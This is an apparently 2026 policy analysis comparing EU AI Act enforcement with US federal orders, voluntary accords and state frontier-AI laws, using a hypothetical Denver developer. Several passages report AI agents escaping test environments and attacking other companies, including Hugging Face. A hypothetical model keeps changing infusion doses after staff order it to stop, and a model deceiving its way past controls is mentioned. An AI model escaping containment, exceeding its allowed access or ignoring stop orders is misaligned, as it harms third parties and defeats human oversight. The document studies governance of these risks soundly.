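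Even if a court accepts the official's argument, the Commission could hardly punish the developer for the weak test environment that caused the accident. If the Act starts to apply only when a model escapes, the developer had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape. The Commission could perhaps punish it for reporting the incident late or failing to limit the damage afterwards.

The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, because the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks also covers risks from a model's development. An agent that attacks other companies during a test is a clear example of such a risk. Bloomberg's sources seem to have this duty in mind when they say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI and Anthropic already offer models in Europe, so they can't claim the Act doesn't apply to them. The duty applies before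 anything goes wrong, so the Commission could ask whether the companies had taken enough care.

The companies can still reasonably argue that "development" in Article 55 means only the development of models that eventually reach the EU market, which would leave the exemption in Article 2 intact for everything else. On this reading, OpenAI would have to manage the risks of testing its next commercial model, but the Act wouldn't cover a research model that it never meant to release. A court could adopt this reading without ignoring either article. How the Act applies to the Hugging Face attack would then depend on what each model was for and what each model did in it, and OpenAI holds most of that information.

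Andrš raises the broader possibility that the Act covers models a developer uses only in-house. She argues that companies "cannot assume that what stays in-house stays out of scope". This matters more as developers use AI to build AI, because a company's most capable model may do a lot of work internally without being sold.

Recital 97 of the Act gives some support to this view. Under the recital, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. This suggests that the duties might apply when the internal work is essential to a product. Suppose Northgate, the invented Denver firm, keeps an unreleased model that writes most of the code for Juniper, the model it sells in Europe. The Commission could argue that the unreleased model is essential to Juniper. It could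 not argue this if Northgate used the model only to plan its staff rota.

But recitals guide the interpretation of a law and don't create duties by themselves. The argument also fits the summer's accidents rather poorly. A model taking a hacking test isn't helping to provide a product in the way a model writing Juniper's code would be, unless the test counts as part of making the product.

The Commission can send OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information under Article 91 whether or not it wins this dispute, because both provide GPAI models in the EU. It would need a firmer legal basis to find that they had broken the Act.

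### Can the AI Office check the answers?

Before August 2026, the Commission had to rely on goodwill to examine a model. The Decoder reported in May that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI about access and that cooperation with Anthropic was proving more difficult. The Commission hadn't yet decided which EU officials would use any access it got. It can now demand access for an evaluation, but the spokesperson's statement in December implies that it hadn't yet done so with either company over the incidents.

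*Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported at the end of July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Virkkunen's figure of more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, may already include them. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models, according to Mätzler.

If the whole safety unit worked only on the 10 or so developers that received the safety questions, there would be about four people for each. That may be enough to read the replies carefully, but it isn't many people to check them. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs after the Hugging Face attack and found three incidents. Four officials couldn't repeat that review by hand, even with all the records.

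The scientific panel adds expertise. According to Uuk, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Punto Informatico lists AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio among its members. But its members are advisers and don't replace full-time inspectors. Virkkunen told reporters in October that advanced models are getting harder to evaluate, and that the work takes a high level of expertise and enough time.

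For now, the Commission depends heavily on what developers report. Three non-profits, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, object to this in an open letter joined by members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on training compute and evaluation results. It also urges the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

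The signatories are campaigning for stricter enforcement, but Virkkunen's remarks support their complaint about verification. She said in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. The threat of a fine may discourage a company from lying, but it helps much less with incidents the company hasn't noticed.

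The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which might help when employees know something their company hasn't reported. But suppose Northgate's agents have escaped from a test three times, and Northgate has noticed only one escape, which it reports honestly. Its employees then have nothing more to reveal. To find the other two escapes, the AI Office would need either Northgate's test records and people able to search them, or victims that had noticed the intrusions and traced them to Northgate in Denver.

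## How the US federal government relies on orders and voluntary commitments

Northgate's staff and servers are in Denver, but no federal agency has powers comparable to the AI Office's over its models. Since 2023, two presidents have mostly asked frontier developers for voluntary commitments and early access to their models. The one order that required developers to report on their training runs lasted less than 15 months.

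### Biden's commitments and his order

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect unreleased model weights, and develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images. They set no deadlines and named no outside testers. No statute required the commitments, so a company that declined to make them would have broken no law.

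The companies said they would keep their voluntary commitments until regulations covering much the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* still cites the commitments as one of the existing building blocks of a federal safety regime.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed that October, was stricter. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which let the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about training runs above 10^26 operations, how they were protecting the weights, and what their safety tests had found. Juniper would have needed more than five times as much computation to reach that threshold.

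Under the Act, anyone who wilfully refused to report risked a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. A large developer could easily pay the fine, so the prison sentence was the more serious penalty. But a developer that reported alarming test results could still release the model the next day, because the order gave the Commerce Department no power to block the release.

In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It hadn't finished the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the reporting duty ended with the order.

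### The Action Plan and the testing agreements

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends more than 90 actions to federal agencies but places no duties on developers. It recommends that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with developers to test frontier models for national-security risks.

CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration has renamed it twice, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

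The centre gets access to models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026, according to the newsletter Superintelligence, and Microsoft signed a broader agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute the same day.

CAISI cannot fine a company for refusing to sign, or block a model that it considers dangerous. Companies sign partly to get the government's help in judging some of the worst risks. As OpenAI points out, the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which no private company can replicate.

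### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It withheld the model from the public, and the White House began drafting an order on testing such models before release. An early draft would have made the testing mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Another draft proposed up to 90 days of government access, while companies wanted 14, according to NDTV's *Trump Orders AI Developers To Share Models With Government Before Release*.

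Trump planned to sign the order in late May but cancelled the ceremony at the last minute. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of it and worried about competition with China, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly called him to object. The version Trump signed on 2 June cut the 90 days to 30.

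Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic-intelligence service, decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials and uses a classified benchmark of the model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The decision doesn't depend on the amount of computation that went into the model or on other dangers, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

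Suppose Northgate wants to give Juniper to some banks and power companies on 1 October, so that they can fix their security flaws, and to the public in November. If it joins the voluntary framework, the process could go like this:

1. While Juniper is still in development, Northgate asks the government whether it qualifies. The NSA's director decides that it does.
2. On 1 September, Northgate gives the government access to Juniper, with protections for its trade secrets.
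3. Northgate and federal officials together choose the banks and power companies that will get the model early.
4. On 1 October, Northgate gives Juniper to these partners. It can do so even if the government's testers are unhappy with the results.

Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which might be weeks or months before the public gets it. News reports, however, generally describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Thirty days is also the maximum, so Northgate could offer only three days.

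Trump cited no particular statute for the order, only his authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Section 3 states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models, so a developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order.

(Section 4 is about crime and directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. It creates no new offences. Northgate's managers could already go to prison for deliberately using Juniper to hack a competitor, but an accidental escape would be much harder to prosecute.)

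A developer might still worry about declining to take part. In Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), David Kappos and Ryan Wichtowski, lawyers at the New York firm Cravath, advise developers to consider how staying out could affect their customers and their relations with the government. Those relations can matter a lot. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic suspended two models for all users in response to an export-control directive. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) suggests that the administration wanted voluntary participation to achieve much the same result as mandatory approval.

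### A framework that few people have read

The order gave officials 60 days to write the framework, and they finished by the beginning of August. But the White House still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or even say whether a company took part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders could not check what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything.

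The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has urged the White House to release the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, a coalition of groups from the left and right has done the same. Stan adds that large companies saw a preview of the rules, while the government mostly left out open-source developers.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and foreign hackers could learn what the NSA worries about. The reason for keeping the procedure secret too is less clear. A small developer like Northgate can't plan a launch around rules it hasn't read, and publishing how officials choose the trusted partners would reveal nothing about hacking.

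### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's accidents, Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* lists the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, for xAI. Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed.

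The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the terms. Each company promises to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems;
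- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

The Accord's promise about controls explicitly covers training. If one of Anthropic's models escaped during training and attacked another company, Anthropic could not plausibly argue that the Accord didn't apply because the model wasn't yet on the market. The Accord is clearer than the AI Act on this point, although nobody can enforce the Accord.

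The audits are a weaker part of the Accord. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Auditors assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a developer could pass with lax controls that work as designed.

The Accord's signatories promised audits before they had written the standard that auditors would need. They have agreed to meet and develop common standards, which could help. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposed federal framework, arguing that its audits and safety evaluations depended on prerequisites that OpenAI hadn't stated.

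Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but like the 2023 commitments, it rests on no statute, so a company can decline to sign, or withdraw later, without a legal penalty. The Accord could still affect a company's liability. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If Juniper damaged a hospital's network, the hospital's lawyers could ask why Northgate had no outside auditor when six larger companies had promised to hire one. A signatory that falsely told customers it had passed an audit might also be liable for deceiving them.

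The name comes from Executive Order 14434, signed the same day, which directs federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order places no obligations on companies. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considers people who still say "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", but he didn't mention a penalty.

Early in October, Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim"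 to have a board committee review their compliance by then. The companies were still agreeing on when to hire auditors more than two months after the signing, and the first full audits are unlikely before 2027.

### The case for orders and promises

Trump's main argument is competition with China. "Whoever wins SI is going to win," he said at the September meeting, and argued that the United States couldn't afford to slow down. Sacks, who opposed the June order, wrote that "unnecessary regulation is the biggest threat to innovation in America". Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, prefers rules for each sector of the economy, according to MeriTalk. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he also rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026.

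The argument that delays would help China is weak against a 30-day test. Anthropic limited Mythos to about 50 organisations from April until June, when it extended access to about 200, so its own caution delayed wider access by longer than the order would have. The argument is stronger against a licence, because an agency with too few experts might take six months to review an application, and the best American and Chinese models are close enough that six months could matter.

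Supporters can also point to the speed and flexibility of this approach. Officials wrote the testing framework in about two months, whereas the Commission could not fine a GPAI provider until two years after the AI Act entered into force. If a new model proved alarmingly good at biology, Trump could extend the framework to biology without waiting for Congress. Altman said that the June order "gets the balance right". Zuckerberg defended the Accord as "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

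But officials can write voluntary rules quickly in part because the rules require little. The Accord's companies gave themselves until the end of December to hire auditors, a deadline more than five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Trump says he sees "tremendous self-policing", and there is some evidence for this. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model failed its safety requirements, and in September it halted the training and testing of its most advanced models. No law required either decision. However, OpenAI halted the work because a model had escaped onto the internet, even though the company had tightened its security after the July attack. Self-policing may stop a company from releasing a model it knows is unsafe, but it hasn't reliably kept models inside their test environments.

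### The case against

Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group, called the June order a step in the right direction but argued that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" and that the government must be able to block the release of dangerous systems. His objection matters most for a developer that is short of money or far behind its competitors, since it has the most to gain from skipping a test. Where OpenAI has behaved well, its conduct is little evidence of what such a company would do.

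Trump could revoke the June order as easily as he revoked Biden's, and so could his successor. The commitments of 2023 produced no federal statute in more than three years. One counterargument is that voluntary rules often lead to binding ones. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the framework could become a foundation for "more substantial federal oversight", and the Accord's signatories accept that it may make sense to put their promises into law one day.

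Critics also worry about how much depends on a few officials. Kappos and Wichtowski report questions about whether "personality-driven" decisions have become the norm, especially after several departures from the White House. Their example is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was reportedly the contact when Amazon raised concerns about Mythos, although he doesn't directly oversee AI testing. The cancelled signing in May is another example, if the reports about Sacks's call are right. Sacks may have helped to delay and weaken the government's main policy on frontier models after he had left his job as AI adviser.

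Opponents of heavy regulation share this worry. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that letting officials help choose trusted partners could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. In November, Cato's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* claimed that the White House's use of its evaluation framework had already shown the danger of arbitrary power.

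Cato proposes a narrow law that would require the government to meet a clear threshold before shutting down a model and to defend any shutdown before a judge. As an example of such a threshold, Cato cites a draft bill by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This would limit officials' discretion, though they would still have to predict whether a model was likely to cause that much harm.

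### Congress after the elections

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January they will run the committees and decide which bills come to a vote. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. The administration has opposed binding safety rules, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), so a veto is a serious possibility. To override one, Democrats would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means as many as 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

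Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main proposals on frontier models:

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments; let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
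| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' developers and operators |
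| SAFE AI Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) | Create a federal process for testing and verifying models |

Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Of the bills with support from both parties, the FRONTIER Act would change the federal approach the most. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release, so the power would cover models used only internally, like the OpenAI model that had the largest role in the Hugging Face attack. Trahan's new version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. If the bill lost its Republican support because of them, it would probably fail in the Senate or be vetoed by Trump.

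Senators have also worked across party lines. In September, Democrat Amy Klobuchar was negotiating a safety bill with Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). That month, Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Neither bill had become law by early December.

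Democrats can seek information from developers without Trump's signature. Their committee leaders in the House have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Developers can ignore that request while Democrats are in the minority, but from January their committees can subpoena documents and testimony about an incident. An executive who defies a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, although Trump's Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute.

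## How far the two regimes differ, duty by duty

Federal AI rules in the US are largely voluntary, but three states have passed laws that frontier developers must obey: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Europe's AI rules are binding, though much of the practical detail is in a Code of Practice that no developer has to sign.

### What the state laws have in common

The three state laws use the same "core regulatory template", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Northgate's Juniper falls between the two thresholds, so it is in the EU's stricter tier but outside all three state laws.

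Most of the duties apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a huge model and little revenue must still publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it would risk little by failing to do either, because the main penalty clauses mention only large developers. The AI Act has no revenue test, and the same start-up would have all the EU's duties for systemic risk.

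The state laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

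### California

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and decides whether a model is ready for release. By the day it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks.

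SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. The AI Act is less clear, because whether it applies to unreleased models is still in dispute.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer that breaks its own framework is also liable, so SB 53 makes a company's published promises legally binding. The weakness is that the developer can change its framework and then has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. If Northgate's framework ruled out releasing a certain kind of model, Northgate could apparently revise the framework, release the model the next day and explain the change several weeks later.

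In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills, both about auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry for them, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but they may want to, because an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone later sues over harm from a model. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls it the first such AI safety law in the nation but describes the framework as voluntary.

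### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

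New York's duties to publish a framework and a report on each new model are nearly the same as California's. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, warned that the remaining differences could affect companies trying to comply with both laws. New York's amended text (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

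New York also requires large developers to give a new office in the Department of Financial Services a statement naming their owners and contacts, and to share the office's costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, although the stated fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day. The office can write its own rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could tighten the regime without passing another law.

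Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, introduces the duties in two stages. From the start of 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and all frontier developers must report incidents within 72 hours. The duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028. The maximum penalties match New York's.

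The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though perhaps only at the developer's offices and without taking notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and whether it has followed the law and its own framework. The audit doesn't assess whether the model is safe, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

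### The comparison

The EU column below combines the AI Act with the Code of Practice. The federal column covers the testing order of June 2026 and the White House Accord.

| Duty or power | EU | Federal government | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Code signatories give it to the AI Office; no general duty to publish it | None | Required | Required | Required from 2028 |
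| Risk assessment before release | Required | Voluntary government testing, for up to 30 days | Large developers publish a summary by release day | Same as California | Same as California, once the framework is due in 2028 |
| Outside evaluation or audit | Outside evaluators normally take part under the Code | Auditors promised in the Accord | Optional; developers disclose how far outsiders took part | Optional; same disclosure | Annual audit from 2028 |
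| Incident reporting | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | No general duty | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Government access to the model | Commission can demand weights and source code | Voluntary agreements | None | None | None |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York |
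| Power to stop a release | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds |

The EU and the US states differ little on frameworks and risk assessments. In both places, a large developer writes down how it will judge severe risks, tests its model, records the results, and chooses the level of risk it will accept. But the AI Office receives the developer's documents in confidence, while California's SB 53 requires publication, with redactions for trade secrets and security. As a result, even people in Europe may learn more about how an American developer handles dangerous capabilities from Californian law than from EU law.

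Illinois will go further than the EU on audits. The Code's outside evaluators help test a model, whereas an Illinois auditor checks the company every year. A developer can have an excellent evaluation of one model and still ignore its own procedures for the next, so it makes sense to require both.

The differences are much larger once an official distrusts a developer. The Commission can demand the weights and have its own experts test the model. None of the three state laws gives officials that power. State officials can read the documents, compare them with the framework and sue. If a company's report is wrong in a way that only a test would reveal, a state would probably need a whistleblower to find out. All three states encourage employees to report problems, and the California and Illinois laws protect those who do.

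Penalties differ even more. For Northgate, California's maximum fine for one violation is less than an hour of sales, while the EU's maximum is $300 million. New York would have to prove about 100 separate violations to reach that sum. The Commission may never impose its maximum, but it can threaten a developer with a far larger fine than a state attorney general can.

Only the EU can stop a release on the grounds that the model is dangerous. If Northgate publishes an honest report describing a serious risk, finds the risk acceptable under its framework and releases the model, it has complied with SB 53, and California cannot use that law to keep the model off the market. The Commission could disagree with Northgate's judgement and request a withdrawal.

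### Reporting a fatal incident

Northgate trains a larger model, Tamarack, with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to bring it under both the AI Act and the state laws. Northgate signs the Code and sells Tamarack in Europe and in all three states. Hospitals in Lyon and Chicago use the model to control infusion pumps.

At 9 a.m. on Monday 3 May 2027, Northgate learns that Tamarack kept changing doses after hospital staff ordered it to stop, and that one patient in each city has died. Other hospitals are still using it. Northgate's deadlines are:

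- **Tuesday 4 May, 9 a.m.:** an appropriate authority, such as the Chicago police. All three state laws set a 24-hour limit when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- **Thursday 6 May, 9 a.m.:** New York's new office, and in Illinois both the emergency management agency and the attorney general.
- **Thursday 13 May:** the AI Office, because the Code allows ten days for a death.
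- **Tuesday 18 May:** California's Office of Emergency Services.

Neither the June order nor the Accord requires Northgate to notify the federal government. Federal rules on medical equipment might, but they would apply equally to a pump without AI.

If Northgate tells nobody, each state might count the missed 24-hour notice and the missed report as two violations. The penalties could then reach $2 million in California and $4 million each in New York and Illinois, or $10 million in total. The EU fine could be 30 times as much, and the Commission could also request that Northgate withdraw Tamarack. The patients' families could sue under ordinary law, and a jury would probably hold Northgate's silence against it.

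The states set short reporting deadlines, but their rules cover fewer incidents than the EU's. Suppose instead that thieves copy Tamarack's weights and nobody gets hurt. Northgate must tell the AI Office within five days. The state laws don't treat the theft as a critical safety incident unless it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm.

The same limit matters for the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. As far as is publicly known, the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report it to California only if the model had used deception to get round the company's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it did. It seems odd that a law about loss of control might not require a report of such a clear example.

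### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress came close to blocking state AI laws in 2025, when a large budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on them. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July, according to Broadband Breakfast. That December, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which tries to discourage state AI laws through lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money.

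Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* describes the act as the first major state AI legislation to pass despite the order. Illinois followed in July.

The White House had more success in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a frontier law with the same 10^26 threshold and a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to its Republican leader. A letter from a Republican president probably matters less to a Democratic governor. Democrats have had full control of six more states since the November elections, according to Lau and colleagues.

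The administration has also tried a legal argument against state AI laws. On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement about them. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement describes a law like Colorado's as pre-empted to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. Even if EPIC is wrong, the argument is hard to apply to SB 53, because Congress hasn't passed a rule for frontier models that could conflict with SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework.

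Congress could settle the matter. In March 2026 the White House asked it to pre-empt state laws that the administration considers too burdensome, as Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) reported. Three proposals since then would override the states to very different degrees:

- The draft Great American AI Act, from June 2026, would stop states from regulating how companies build models for three years. In return, large developers would face federal audits every six months and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).
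- The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would bar "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the three state laws.
- Lori Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would make the federal rules a minimum, so that stricter state laws survived.

(Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft from March would displace state law only where the two conflict, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.)

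A federal minimum could be difficult to apply. If a federal law required reports within 48 hours but no audit, Illinois's law would be weaker on reporting and stricter on audits. Congress would need to say whether judges should compare the laws as a whole or duty by duty.

The usual argument for pre-emption is that companies can't cope with 50 sets of rules. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA made this argument at a debate in December, citing state laws that require websites to verify users' ages but limit the personal data they can collect to do so. Those requirements do conflict, but they have nothing to do with SB 53. CCIA's chief economist also estimates that pre-emption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, nearly all of it from higher tax revenue as AI is adopted faster. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers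 state AI laws in general.

For frontier developers, the patchwork of state laws currently consists of three similar ones. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours and hires an auditor who meets Illinois's standard has dealt with most of the differences among them. All three states allow officials to accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard on incident reporting, though Illinois requires that the federal standard include audits. The patchwork argument would be stronger if 20 states passed frontier laws with different thresholds.

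Fiefia objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". He is right that a freeze could outlast several generations of models, but one with audits twice a year and daily penalties might still make developers more careful than current state laws do. Opponents have a better case against pre-emption that offers little in exchange.

By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these proposals, the Federal Trade Commission's statement was still a proposal, and Colorado had replaced its law before any court ruled on the suits against it. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on 1 January.

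### Are the regimes converging?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the Californian and New York laws with parts of the AI Act because all of them generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. A separate Illinois bill, *SB3444* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), would, as introduced, limit developers' liability for critical harms if they published safety documents. The bill would treat developers as having met that condition if they agreed to be bound by the EU's safety requirements.

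The two regimes do converge for a developer that intends to comply. Northgate can use much the same tests for the AI Office, California and New York, and the same staff can write the reports. Skadden already suggests that developers consider how to fit Illinois's requirements into their programmes for California and New York. This is easier because California and New York both ended up with milder laws than their legislatures had first passed.

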